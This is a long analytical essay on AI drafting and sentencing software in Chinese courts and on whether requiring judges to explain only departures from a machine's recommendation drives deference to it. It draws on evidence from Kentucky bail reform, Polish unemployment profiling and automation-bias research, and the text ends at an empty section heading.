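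The official case for drafting assistants, which the court makes in the white paper, is that AI should relieve judges of repetitive work so that they can spend more time listening, establishing facts, explaining and judging. Fu Luqi, a senior Shenzhen judge, told the state news agency Xinhua that the software flagged inconsistencies in loan agreements and interest rates. She asked further questions and resolved a long dispute in a single hearing. A judge who handles complex company cases told Liu that he could write everything down and still miss a detail, but the AI would not forget it.

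These are good reasons to let software read a file, but weaker reasons to expect more thought per case, because judges evidently used at least some of the saved time to close more cases. On the calculation above, the time available per case fell by about 80 minutes, while drafting a document became roughly 55 minutes faster. Faster reading of files may account for the other 25 minutes or so. But if the main aim were to give judges more time to think, the number of cases per judge would probably have risen by much less than 50%.

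Liu and Li raise a different concern, which applies even if judges have plenty of time. A judge who writes out the reasons for a decision sometimes discovers that they are weak. The model can produce a neat argument for whatever outcome the judge gives it, so the judge may lose that chance to reconsider. Liu calls this an "echo of bias". In HKU Bulletin (2025), the University of Hong Kong's magazine, he adds that the convenience may make judges less likely to write and think thoroughly.

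If the judge in the loan case had wrongly believed the friend, the software would have written an equally fluent defence of that outcome. Liu and Li's experiment with real judges found mixed evidence, and Liu still calls the effect a hypothesis. His concern carries some weight because he generally favours the technology and was one of the two people who wrote the Shenzhen guidelines.

The software can also influence the decision before any draft exists, for example by ranking similar cases. Chen Bing and Xu Qidi (2026), in *人工智能司法应用须守住人本底线*, see the same risk in options selected by default. They would therefore not divide court work into clerical tasks that AI may do and judgments that it may not. A summary of evidence looks clerical, but if it omits a message in which the woman thanked her friend for "the first 80,000", the judge may decide the case without knowing about it. The judge would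 still have made every decision personally, which would satisfy the guidelines. Chen Bing and Xu want judges to be able to understand the basis for an output, check the key facts and reject the output, so that they do more than sign it.

How often judges do this is unknown. No public study from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure how much Chinese judges edit AI drafts, or how many errors have passed from a draft into a signed judgment. By the end of August 2026, Shenzhen's system had helped write 678,000 documents, a total that includes both drafts judges rewrote and drafts they signed unread. The court could probably tell them apart, since the system records its own analysis and the judge's decisions.

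## Who gains power over judges when departures are recorded?

Court leaders gain the most direct power. They can read the record of a judge's departure, hold back some judgments and influence the judge's appraisal. The Supreme People's Court gains power over the standards that judges depart from, and the Communist Party gains a more dependable way to intervene in sensitive cases. Software companies can influence what counts as a departure, but the evidence that they gain power over judges is weak. The records can expose bribery and, to some extent, restrain leaders who intervene in cases.

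### Who can see the record

Suppose the judge in the shop theft case keeps the eight-month sentence after an alert that thieves in similar cases got about 12 months. When courts worked on paper, the division head learned of such a sentence only from a report or a draft judgment. Fan argues that this has changed because judges and their supervisors now share one digital platform for handling cases. Supervisors can see each judge's cases, the stage each has reached, what the judge did at each step and how far those actions deviate from a preset standard.

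Fan compares the arrangement to the panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed so that a guard in a central tower could watch any prisoner unseen. The French philosopher Michel Foucault later used it as a model of modern discipline, in which people police themselves because they might be under observation. On this view, the division head doesn't need to open the theft file to influence the judge. The judge knows that the platform keeps the history, that the head could open it today or in three years, and that the judge cannot watch the head in return.

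In *司法人工智能的重塑效应及其限度* (2020), Ma Changshan uses the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. Ma argues that digital courts let judges, lawyers and parties see one another on more equal terms. The two scholars are largely describing different things. Ma's best examples are video hearings and electronic evidence, which are visible to the parties, whereas Fan is mainly concerned with the judge's internal work, which the parties don't see.

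Events since 2020 support Fan's view. He reports that from 2023 the courts strictly limited online publication of judgments and outsiders' use of court data, while supervision inside the courts grew. Fan also mentions that courts in one area record audio and video of panels' deliberations, even though deliberations are supposed to be secret.

| Who | What they can see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
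| Court leaders | The judge's cases, steps and any measured deviation | Demand a report, hold back some judgments, send a case to a meeting or committee |
| Trial management office | Deadlines, case data and quality indicators | Track progress and set targets for judges |
| Higher court | The file on appeal and, in Jiangxi province, data from the case platform | Change the result, assess judges and leaders |
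| Parties | Recordings of the hearing, and the judgment | Appeal, or ask the court to check the judge's conduct at the hearing |
| Public | Some live-streamed hearings and published judgments | Criticise or analyse a judge's decisions |

### Leaders' review of draft judgments

Since 2023 the SPC has promoted a procedure called 阅核, roughly "read and check", in which a court leader reads a finished judgment before the court prints it. The SPC argues that the earlier reforms left judges with too few constraints and made leaders unwilling, afraid or unable to supervise, which lowered the quality and consistency of judgments. Two court managers whom Fan interviewed disagreed, and one thought that quality and efficiency had risen.

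Fan describes how the review works:

1. The platform automatically sends a leader any draft that falls under compulsory review. This covers the four types of sensitive case from the 2015 reforms, plus others that courts select by subject, by judge or by level of court. Some of the remaining cases reach a leader through random checks or at the judge's own request.
2. The leader reads the draft, and can also open the file or ask the judge for a report.
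3. A leader who objects may edit the wording but not the outcome. The leader can ask the judge to reconsider, or send the case to the professional judges' meeting or the adjudication committee.
4. The court cannot print the judgment until the leader approves it.

Scholars disagree about how much this changes. One view is that leaders still only check judgments, since they cannot rewrite the outcome. The legal scholar Long Zongzhi, whom Fan quotes, argues that a judge's decision now takes effect only after an administrator approves it. Fan calls the power to withhold approval a veto, but sees the procedure as an extension of older supervision.

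Long's account is closer to what a judge faces. If the division head won't approve an eight-month sentence for the thief and the judge won't change it, the case can go to the adjudication committee, whose decision binds the judge. Court leaders dominate its membership. A single leader therefore can't impose 12 months, but can have the committee decide the case instead of the judge.

The review also reaches many more cases than the supervision it builds on. Before the review, courts marked only about 2% of cases as one of the four sensitive types, according to figures Fan cites. Judges had a reason not to mark them, because a marked case needed a leader's signature and the delay hurt their record. In one court Fan studied, division heads now read at least 10% of the cases open to random checks.

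Under the SPC's rules, a court may exempt a category of case from compulsory review if "intelligent assistance" or a similar mechanism has already made outcomes uniform. If later checks find high rates of appeal, reversal or complaint, the court should bring the category back under review. Suppose a court exempts theft cases because its sentences closely follow the software's predictions, and the division head stops reading the judgments. If a few judges often depart from the predictions and their sentences lead to appeals, the court could bring back review for all their colleagues too.

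### How a departure reaches a judge's appraisal

In 2023 the SPC began testing a new set of quality indicators, and in 2024 it applied them nationwide. The 26 indicators include how many cases courts close on time, how long an average case takes and how many cases each judge closes. The SPC set a range it considers reasonable for 20 of them. Courts hold monthly, quarterly and annual meetings to discuss their results.

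None of the indicators Fan describes counts alerts or departures, but a departure can affect them indirectly. One indicator divides the number of trial and enforcement proceedings by the number of disputes. If 1,000 disputes lead to 1,420 proceedings because some go on to appeal, retrial or enforcement, the ratio is 1.42. The SPC's range for 2024 was 1.41 to 1.54.

A primary court that Fan studied set a target of 1.42 for 2023. Its managers converted this into three annual targets for judges: how often the parties accept a first judgment, how often they apply for a retrial, and how often the losing side complies voluntarily. A judge who missed the targets lost points in the annual appraisal and could not win an award.

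In the shelving dispute, the panel wanted to award 120,000 yuan, although similar cases pointed to 65,000. The supplier would have good reason to appeal, and the intermediate court might well restore the usual amount. The appeal would add a proceeding to the court's ratio and lower the judge's acceptance rate. The shop might also appeal an award of 65,000, but with less hope of success. Fan therefore proposes that courts stop marking judges down for reversals in difficult cases, where judges at different levels can reasonably disagree.

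A departure can hurt the judge's figures in other ways. Any extra review or meeting delays the end of the case. Courts also re-examine a sample of closed cases, and small errors in the facts, the law or the drafting can count against the judge even if the result was right. The judge's use of the Case Database may also count in the appraisal.

Under the rules, judges who get a bad appraisal can lose their annual bonus, a year's credit towards promotion or even their post hearing cases. The managers Fan interviewed described weaker incentives. One said the pay of good and bad performers differed by 1,000 yuan a year, which "is about the same as nothing". Colleagues took turns winning awards, and promotion depended on too many things besides appraisals.

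All of Fan's interviewees were court presidents, division heads or heads of management offices. They know how much money is at stake, but they are not the best sources on how much a poor score worries an ordinary judge.

The figures matter more to court presidents than to judges. One manager called the president the real beneficiary of good indicators, because they are closely tied to the president's promotion. Another admitted that judges were already working towards the numbers. A president can therefore have a strong reason to discourage unusual judgments even when the judge has little money to lose.

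### What records can expose

Bribery is hard to detect in a single judgment. A judge who gives one thief a lighter sentence than expected may have a good reason, but if the same judge has given five clients of one lawyer a third less than the expected sentence, someone should ask why. Ma expects data analysis to make it easier to find sham lawsuits and cases decided by connections, favours or money.

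Some courts have built software to detect corruption. The intermediate court in Taizhou, Zhejiang province, uses a "clean justice" system with 60 risk indicators and red, yellow and blue warnings, according to Fan. He gives no figures for how much corruption it has found.

Alerts about individual sentences are a weak defence against a corrupt judge who knows the threshold. If the software predicts 12 months and allows a gap of 25%, the judge can take a bribe for a nine-month sentence without triggering an alert. A search for patterns across many cases, like the one Wu proposed, would be more likely to catch this judge.

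Recording departures also addresses an old problem with court leaders' power to approve judgments. *Automating intervention in Chinese justice* (Papagianneas, 2023) describes how they used this power with wide discretion and little transparency, which led to widespread corruption and unlawful interference. Under Hu Jintao, China's leader until 2012, officials also pressed courts to change decisions to appease the public. An official who wants a light sentence for a relative now has to find a judge who is willing to have an unusual sentence on record.

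Defendants can also benefit. If a judge drafts a sentence of 16 months for a thief and similar offenders got 12, an alert gives someone a reason to review the sentence before the man goes to prison. Papagianneas and Junius note in *Fairness and justice through automation in China's smart courts* that official accounts present smart courts as a way to make justice fairer, and that could be true for a defendant facing an arbitrary sentence.

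Some judges may welcome a leader's approval. An acquittal can anger the police and prosecutors, leaving a judge who signs it alone exposed. Fan suggests letting judges request review by court leaders when they plan an acquittal or a sentence below the legal minimum, so that the whole court faces any pressure from Party or government bodies. Unlike compulsory review, this would happen only if the judge asked for it.

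Judges can also use this kind of protection to avoid responsibility. Fan notes that panels may send cases to the adjudication committee to spread the blame for a possible mistake. The protection also helps little if the pressure comes through the court president, who usually heads the court's Party group and whose appraisal depends partly on local Party and government bodies.

### Do records restrain the leaders too?

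Under the responsibility reforms, leaders have to leave a record when they intervene in a case. Research that Papagianneas reviews found that this made them more hesitant to intervene, because they could not tell how an intervention would affect their own appraisal. Judges, who had become responsible for their cases for life, also resisted interventions more.

The research also found that leaders avoided registering their interventions, even lawful ones. Because they influence judges' careers, they can persuade a judge to leave an intervention out of the record. The judge may also agree because a record could trigger an investigation that damages everyone involved.

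Jiangxi's high court built a platform that Papagianneas sees as a response to this problem. The software looks for the four types of sensitive case and notifies a leader, who must choose a supervisory measure on the platform. The software records the choice, and a higher court can use the data to assess leaders as well as judges.

When an appeal court changes a judgment or sends it back, the original judge can object on the same platform, and the appeal judge can defend the decision. If they still disagree, a committee reviews the case, and the platform permanently stores its opinions. The court acknowledged in its own report that original judges were reluctant to object and that appeal judges disliked it when they did. Some local courts had also made little use of the platform.

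A court platform can record only what people do on it. Judges have to use it to finish a case, so it records their actions automatically, but leaders can still give them instructions by phone. Papagianneas points out that the Supreme People's Court's November 2021 guidance lists the measures leaders may take but does not explicitly forbid oral instructions or explain how to record supervision.

Records may even encourage leaders to intervene. Their appraisals cover how well they supervise, so a leader with no interventions on file could look negligent. Under the 2021 guidance, the listed measures do not count as improper interference if leaders stay within their authority, and the review of drafts has since made intervention routine. A record is therefore more likely to deter a secret favour than to limit open supervision, such as a division head's objection to the eight-month sentence through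 the proper channel.

### Court leaders and the Supreme People's Court

The evidence of increased power is strongest for court leaders. Shuai and Luo both describe alerts or explanations that go to them, and the review in place since 2023 gives them a formal way to stop a judgment. But leaders have limited time, and several of Fan's interviewees said they often could not explain what the figures meant for the way judges handled cases. Leaders also answer to the higher court and to local Party and government bodies, and they pass much of that pressure on to judges. For example, a court president who has to keep the area free of unrest gives judges targets for appeals and petitions.

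The SPC gains a different kind of power because it helps define which outcomes count as normal. It selects the cases in the Case Database, sets the quality indicators and runs the national platform. By the end of 2021, software in 3,256 courts could automatically send judges similar cases, according to a report that Fan cites.

Fan mainly objects to the kind of consistency this produces. He draws on the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that judges should work out the purpose behind a rule and apply it in a way that fits the law's principles. A judge who does this will sometimes depart from the usual result. In the shelving dispute, the panel might conclude that courts reduce penalties to protect suppliers from excessive claims, and that a supplier who delayed on purpose does not deserve the full reduction. If appraisals and reviews push the panel back to 65,000 yuan, the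 result will match similar cases even though nobody has answered the panel's argument.

Fan adds that under supervision, the court's leaders and committees, rather than the judge, keep the power to create or change a standard. An SPC official might fairly reply that a primary court panel should not make policy for the country by setting new standards, but this objection is weaker when the panel only wants to decide whether an existing standard fits unusual facts.

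The SPC also has less control than its statistics suggest. In July 2024 it announced that 23 of the 26 indicators had improved from the previous year, and that the national averages for all 20 indicators with a set range fell within that range. One of Fan's interviewees believed that courts had achieved this by controlling which cases they registered. If that is right, the SPC can make courts improve their figures without knowing whether judges decide cases any better.

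### The Party

Papagianneas makes the fullest argument that the Party gains power. In the legal system he describes, judges decide ordinary disputes by legal rules, but the Party can suspend those rules when its interests are at stake. The courts therefore need to leave judges alone in most cases while still finding the few that need political attention. Software can help by automatically identifying sensitive cases and notifying a leader. In his account, automation serves the reform of supervision at least as much as it helps judges. The China Story's *Smart Courts* likewise concludes that the technology gives the party-state more and better political control over the judicial process.

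Ideology makes the solution more attractive. Papagianneas's dissertation, *Smart courts, smart justice?*, links the official belief in scientific justice to Marxist-Leninist ideas about objective decision-making. Someone who believes the facts of a theft lead to a scientifically correct sentence would see eight months instead of 12 as an error to correct, while someone who thinks reasonable judges can differ would first want to hear the judge's reasons.

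Fan's interviews support part of this account. One manager saw the review of drafts mainly as a way to teach young judges, who knew the law but lacked a sense of a case's political and social effects. Officials have also written openly about including political requirements in the indicators for judges.

There is better evidence of what the courts intended than of what happened. Papagianneas studied model projects through reports that court officials wrote for other officials, and he makes no claim about how judges and leaders use the systems. Supervision also need not involve contact between Party officials and judges, because court leaders are Party members with political responsibilities and can apply the Party's priorities themselves. The shop theft would probably interest nobody outside the court.

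In February 2025 the Party called for digital courts, and Shanghai's high court cited a Party document from that month when it ordered software for the second phase of its digital court programme. The programme therefore has support from above the Supreme People's Court, and this helps courts justify the spending. This doesn't show that Party officials choose what triggers an alert.

Recording departures could also give central Party leaders more control over judges, partly at the expense of local leaders. A record that higher courts can read makes it riskier for a county official to try to influence a judge privately. Papagianneas attributes some of the success of the responsibility reforms to the concentration of power under Xi Jinping, which gave local institutions more reason to follow central orders.

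### The companies that build the software

The law professor Zhang Linghan has warned that technology companies might erode judicial power, and Ma's account of computer code suggests how. Someone has to turn a legal rule into code, and whoever controls the code gets another chance to interpret the rule or even rewrite it. Two teams of programmers working separately with the same data and plan may well write programs that give different results.

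But Ma expects the courts to benefit. Judicial bodies and technical experts mostly write the code, with few lawyers, scholars or members of the public involved, and Ma thinks the judicial bodies will tend to build in their own preferences. The Shenzhen and Shanghai projects fit this description, since the courts specified what the software should do.

Zhang's warning applies best to decisions that a court leaves open, such as the alert thresholds missing from Shanghai's specification. If the court doesn't set them later, the supplier's engineers will have to. If the expected sentence is 12 months, the judge's eight-month draft is a third shorter, so it triggers an alert at a threshold of 25% but not at 40%. By choosing the threshold, the engineers would decide whether the division head hears about the sentence, even though their company has no say in the judge's appraisal.

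## Does having to explain disagreement make people follow the machine?

Having to explain disagreement but not agreement gives people a reason to follow a machine even when they think it is probably wrong, but how strongly they respond is less clear. Bail judges in Kentucky had to give a reason for rejecting a recommendation, and the median judge still rejected about two-thirds. Staff at Polish job centres had a similar duty and changed fewer than 4% of the computer's classifications. Neither result shows what the same people would have done with the same advice if they hadn't had to explain.

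### What a cost on disagreement does

In the shop theft case, the judge favours eight months and the software expects 12. Let p be the judge's own estimate of the probability that 12 months is wrong. Departing gains G if 12 months is wrong and loses L if it is right. Explaining the departure costs c, which covers the effort of writing and the exposure to a division head's questions. If agreeing counts as zero, then:

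value of departing = pG − (1 − p)L − c

The judge departs when this value is above zero, which happens when:

p > (L + c) ÷ (G + L)

Suppose G and L are both 10. If explaining is no burden, c is 0 and the threshold is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5, so the judge departs whenever 12 months is more likely wrong than right. If c is 4, the threshold rises to 14 ÷ 20, or 0.7, and a judge who is 60% sure that 12 months is wrong still imposes it. If c reaches 10, the threshold is 1, and even a judge who is certain that 12 months is wrong gains nothing by departing.

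A court can bring the threshold back down without abolishing explanations. If the judge has to write reasons for a 12-month sentence too, agreeing also takes an effort of 4, so the two efforts cancel out and the threshold returns to 0.5. Shuai's proposal that judges always give their own reasons would work this way if they couldn't just paste in the software's.

A higher threshold for departing can also improve decisions, because judges may be overconfident. Suppose that when a judge feels 60% sure the software is wrong, it is wrong only 40% of the time. In 100 such cases, departing gains 10 in each of the 40 where the software is wrong and loses 10 in each of the other 60, a net loss of 200. An explanation burden of 4 prevents all 100 departures and so avoids that loss. If the judge's confidence were accurate, the same departures would gain 600 and lose 400, and the burden would prevent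 a net gain of 200. (These totals measure the quality of the decisions and leave out the judge's effort.) To know whether the burden helps, a court would have to know how often its judges are right when they disagree with the software, which it can't learn from the number of departures.

p is fixed in the model, but writing out reasons can change a judge's mind. A judge who tries to justify eight months may find the argument weak, or may notice a fact in the file that makes it stronger. The duty to explain could therefore improve one judge's decision and discourage another from making a good one.

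Blame can raise the threshold even if the judge doesn't have to explain anything. If the judge follows the software and the sentence turns out to be wrong, people put part of the blame on the software, so avoiding that mistake is worth less to the judge. G might fall from 10 to 6. If the judge departs and the software was right, the judge looks worse than if there had been no recommendation, so L might rise from 10 to 14. With c at zero, the threshold is then 14 ÷ 20, or 0.7, the same as when c is 4 and G and L are both 10. Someone who sees only the judge's decisions cannot tell whether blame or the need to explain raised the threshold.

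### Kentucky's bail judges

After an arrest in Kentucky, a court employee interviews the defendant and phones a judge within 24 hours. The judge has a few minutes to decide whether the defendant must put up money to leave jail. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied how these decisions changed when judges began to receive recommendations in June 2011.

The algorithm was a checklist that added points for factors such as a pending case or an earlier failure to appear in court. Kentucky had used some form of risk score since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*. In the version that Albright studied, judges heard only the risk level, which was low for 0 to 5 points, moderate for 6 to 13 and high for 14 to 24.

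From 8 June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not set money bail for low-risk or moderate-risk defendants, but made no recommendation for high-risk ones. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32% of cases, so the legislature was asking for a big change. With the same scores, it could have matched existing practice by recommending release without money bail only below 4 points instead of below 14.

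The duty to explain departures was very light. Judges had to give a reason only when they rejected the recommendation, and a few words on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough.

Kentucky did require written reasons for some related decisions. Under the Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), most defendants who stay in jail earn a credit of $100 a day towards their bail, and a court that denies someone release through this credit must explain why in a written order. Another section of the statutes requires release without bail for drug charges that may lead to presumptive probation, unless the court finds a danger or a risk of flight, in which case it must write down why it refused. Because that rule depends on the charge rather than the score, Kentucky is poor evidence on written explanations for rejecting an algorithm.

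Albright studied about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. In the simplest comparison, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31% among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants, for whom judges got no recommendation.

The second comparison is between defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk. After the reform, there was a recommendation for defendants with 13 points but not for those with 14, although the two groups were nearly the same risk. Defendants just below the line were then 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail. Before the reform, when nobody got a recommendation, the gap was already 6.5 percentage points, because "high risk" sounds worse than "moderate risk" and because defendants just above the line more often had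 an earlier felony conviction. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation, an increase of about 40% in lenient decisions over the base rate of 16%.

Even that figure may be too high, because the reform also made judges consider the risk level, which some had ignored. To estimate how often judges had already been using it, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. Crossing that line changed the chance of lenient bail by 7.9 points before the reform and 9.9 points after. The ratio is 0.80, so judges had probably been using the levels in about 80% of cases before the reform. After this correction, the recommendation accounts for between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30% to 40%.

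A further test used people accused of minor offences who had no points. Any judge could already see that they were low risk, so the recommendation added no information. Release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation shields judges from blame, because a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can point out that the legislature recommended release. The evidence for this motive is mostly anecdotal. In Milwaukee, for example, a prosecutor faced calls for removal over low bail for a man who later killed, partly because the decision did not fit the risk assessment. The current abstract of Albright's paper states the conclusion more broadly, as a change in "the cost of certain decisions", and does not mention liability.

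In the model above, blame changes G and L, while the duty to give a reason changes c. Kentucky introduced both on the same day, so the 30% to 40% includes the effect of each. Saying two words on the phone takes a judge very little effort, so blame is the likelier cause of most of the increase. But some judges may simply have been obeying the legislature, since under the statute a court "shall" release a low-risk defendant without money bail, which is stronger than a recommendation.

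The study has other limits. Kentucky changed its scoring method in March 2011, so there are less than three months of data from before the reform. The court's data also don't record what the judge and the employee said on the phone, so nobody can tell how often judges gave a reason or what it was. Albright also measured what judges decided, but not whether they decided well.

Two other studies that Albright cites show how much recommendations can influence officials. Bushway, Owens and Piehl found in 2012 that errors in calculating the sentence recommended by official guidelines affected the sentences judges imposed. The missed surrender in the theft case could affect a sentence in the same way. Hausman found in 2024 that releases from US immigration detention fell by half after the authorities removed release recommendations from their software. The software's predictions changed at the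 same time, so removing the recommendations may not account for all of the fall.

### How often Kentucky judges still said no

The recommendations had a large effect on Kentucky's judges, but the judges still rejected many of them. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, reports that the median judge released only 37% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, and so rejected the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. Albright's figures imply a lower rejection rate of about 54%, since 31% plus 15 points means 46% of these defendants avoided money bail. The rates may differ because Albright's is an average over all cases rather than the figure for the median judge, or because the two studies cover different periods.

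Stevenson and Doleac also found that the share of these defendants released before trial rose only from 63% to 67%. Full compliance would have raised the share by 37 points. The rise was probably small because many defendants who no longer had to pay bail could have paid it.

Judges outside Kentucky have also often overridden recommendations. Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* cites a federal court's finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute criticises researchers for assuming, without evidence, that officials rely uncritically on such tools, when judges differ widely in how far they follow them.

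Stevenson and Doleac point to elections. Most American states elect their trial judges, and a judge who wants to keep the job has a strong incentive not to look soft on crime. For such a judge, the danger of releasing someone who then commits a robbery far outweighs the bother of saying "flight risk". A small burden of explaining, c, has little effect when L is already much larger than G. Suppose L is 30, G is 10, and the recommendation is to release. Setting bail departs from the recommendation but is the safe choice, so L and G swap roles, and the judge 's possible loss is 10 and possible gain is 30. The judge sets bail at any p above 0.25 if c is 0, and above 0.35 if c is 4.

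### Why Polish staff seldom said no

Poland's labour ministry used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) reconstructs how it worked from ministry documents, some of which a watchdog group had obtained after going to court. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of help, such as training and subsidised jobs, but could lose all their entitlements if they didn't cooperate. People in profile III did not have to look for work and had no right to the regular programmes.

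The software used the answers to 24 questions. Eight came from existing records, and a case-worker chose the other 16 from fixed lists while interviewing the person. Each answer, or combination of answers, scored 0 to 8 points. The software added up the points on two scales, multiplied the totals by set coefficients and compared the result with fixed boundaries to recommend a profile. The case-worker had to justify the choice of profile only when overriding the recommendation.

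*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) reports that staff corrected fewer than 4% of profiles. This figure doesn't show that the duty to justify corrections kept the number down, because no comparison group received the same profiles without that duty. There are also other explanations. An article from HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, reports that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category at all.

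Case-workers could also disagree without recording a correction. Suppose a man registers because he wants both a job and public health insurance. The software accepts only one main reason, and it treats wanting insurance as a sign that he is harder to employ. A case-worker who thinks he should get training can choose "help finding a job", which may keep him out of profile III. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur report that case-workers sometimes used the answers to influence the result, so the 4% understates how often staff disagreed.

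A judge using Shanghai's planned sentencing tool could do the same, by stretching the facts to get a lower range, for example by recording a surrender that never happened, instead of openly departing from the proposed range. That would be worse than an open departure, because the sentence would look ordinary to an appeal court.

The low correction rate does not mean the profiles were accurate either. The ministry adjusted the formula to put about 20% of people in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III, and later changed the targets to 15%, 70% and 15%. The law required the profiles to reflect people's needs, but the ministry did no statistical analysis to make them do so. Staff still accepted more than 96% of the results. The government withdrew the system after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it for breaching data protection requirements, not for its low correction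 rate.

| | Kentucky | Poland |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Judge, in a short phone call | Case-worker, after an interview |
| What following requires | No reason | No reason |
| What departing requires | A few spoken words | A justification |
| Departures | About two-thirds for the median judge | Below 4% |
| Comparison | Before and after, by risk level | None that isolates the duty |
| Main problem | Advice and duty began together | Staff could adjust the answers instead |

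The gap between the two departure rates is too large for the duty to explain departures to account for alone. Kentucky's judges received advice that clashed with their usual practice and faced voters who might punish leniency. Polish case-workers had helped to produce the result by entering the answers. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) identifies four kinds of factors that shaped how Polish staff checked the algorithm: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

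### Answering for accuracy or for disagreement

People also follow machines when nobody asks them to explain anything. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Skitka's *Automation*, an older report for NASA, separates two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

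In one experiment in the report, 80 students flew a simple flight simulation with 100 events that needed a response. Some had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid stayed silent at six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid gave a wrong instruction at six other events. Students knew that their gauges, unlike the aid, were always right, yet they followed the wrong instruction an average of 3.92 times out of six.

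The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Overall, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 events, and those without it to about 84. A court that removed its software because judges sometimes follow bad advice might lose more good decisions than it gained.

These students followed wrong instructions even though they didn't have to justify disobeying them. A judge who accepts a 12-month recommendation may likewise be trying to save mental effort rather than avoid writing an explanation. If so, removing the duty to explain would not make the judge read the file.

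Making people answer for their work can improve their performance, according to a thesis by Wilkins at Arizona State University, which cites an experiment published by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 2000. Wilkins also cites research from the 1980s in which accountability reduced certain biases and led people to think in more complex ways, but notes that little of this research concerns people working with machines.

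A judge who is accountable for accuracy, and not only for explaining departures, has to be ready to defend the theft sentence whether it is eight months or 12. In the model, this raises both G and L, because being right matters more whichever way the judge decides. If both rise from 10 to 20 and the burden of explaining a departure stays at 4, the threshold falls from 0.7 to 24 ÷ 40, or 0.6. The judge also has more reason to check the file, which can make p more accurate, whereas a judge who answers only for departures has little reason to check a recommendation before accepting it.

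Telling people that they are accountable may not be enough to make them check the machine. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in simulated flights and found that holding them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors, but the researchers found this pattern afterwards, and careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable.

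Mosier and colleagues also report that pilots in the same experiment were likely to "remember" cues that had not been there when they described their decisions. This makes written explanations harder to rely on, because a judge who explains a sentence after an alert could honestly describe a comparison or a check that never took place.

Public scrutiny can also increase deference without improving decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* examines American bail judges who face competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking another term were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Voters were judging them on visible mistakes, and that pressure is closer to a duty to explain departures than to a fair test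 of accuracy.

The judges in Liu and Li's experiment had no recommended outcome to reject. None of these studies isolates the effect of having to explain disagreement, because none compares people who must explain only disagreement with people who get the same advice but must explain either every decision or none.

### What Chinese court figures can show

Disagreeing with a recommendation can take a Chinese judge far more work than it took a judge in Kentucky. The panel in the shelving dispute, for example, might have to go through two meetings. If the model is right, Chinese judges should defer more often than Kentucky judges did. The effect could still be small where judges rarely disagree with the software or can dismiss an alert with one click.

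The Chinese figures do not establish whether having to explain disagreement makes judges follow the machine. Wu's study of Beijing sentences doesn't compare courts or years, so it cannot show whether differences between judges shrank after a court installed new software. Luo reports that judges must justify deviations but doesn't count how many changed their drafts instead. Shenzhen's lower appeal and reversal rates may be partly due to its management reforms, and even measuring the effect of its drafting assistant separately would reveal little about the effect of deviation alerts.

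A fall in variation would also be hard to interpret. Suppose the court that gave the five thieves 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 months introduces alerts for any sentence more than 25% from the average. If judges move each sentence just far enough to avoid an alert, the sentences become 9, 9, 12, 15 and 15 months. The average is still 12, but the standard deviation falls from 6.3 months to 3. The court could present this as a success for "similar judgments for similar cases", even if the thief who got four months had a good claim to leniency and now spends five more months in prison.

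Appeals would not reliably reveal the mistake. The two thieves whose sentences fell have less reason to appeal, and the two whose sentences rose have more, so the number of appeals might not change. An appeal court that consults the same average may also see nothing wrong with a nine-month sentence.

The sentences might be better evidence. If judges were reconsidering each case on its merits, their new sentences would probably spread across the permitted range. A cluster at 9 and 15 months, just inside the limits, would suggest they were trying to avoid the alert.

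## Do these rules reverse human review of AI?

A court reverses human review of AI if judges can accept the software's answer without giving reasons but must defend any other answer to someone who treats the software as the standard. Among the Chinese arrangements, only the deviation alerts in Luo's account clearly fit this description. The rules on similar cases fit it in part, the 2022 Opinions do not fit it, and drafting assistants cause a different problem. Other countries also make judges explain departures from a benchmark, so the objection cannot rest only on the duty to explain.

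### The argument for a reversal

The argument has three premises:

1. Human review means that a machine's proposal takes effect only if a person agrees to it.
2. If people have to explain only disagreement, they can agree without giving any reasons.
3. Giving reasons takes effort and exposes the judge to criticism.

The conclusion that the court reviews the judge's opinion instead of the software's recommendation follows only if nobody else checks the recommendations that judges accept. A judge may also study the file, conclude that the software is right and sign without comment. That is real review, but the court can't tell it apart from signing without reading.

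Suppose a court decides 1,000 theft cases and the software proposes the wrong sentence in 100 of them. Judges depart from its proposals in 60 cases, rightly in 40 and wrongly in 20. Court leaders read all 60 explanations. At best they correct the 20 wrong departures, and at worst they also talk judges out of some of the 40 right ones. Judges accept the remaining 60 of the software's 100 wrong proposals, and nobody reviews those cases again. The judges do review the software and catch 40 of its mistakes, but the court checks only their decisions to depart from it.

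### Which premises hold in Chinese courts

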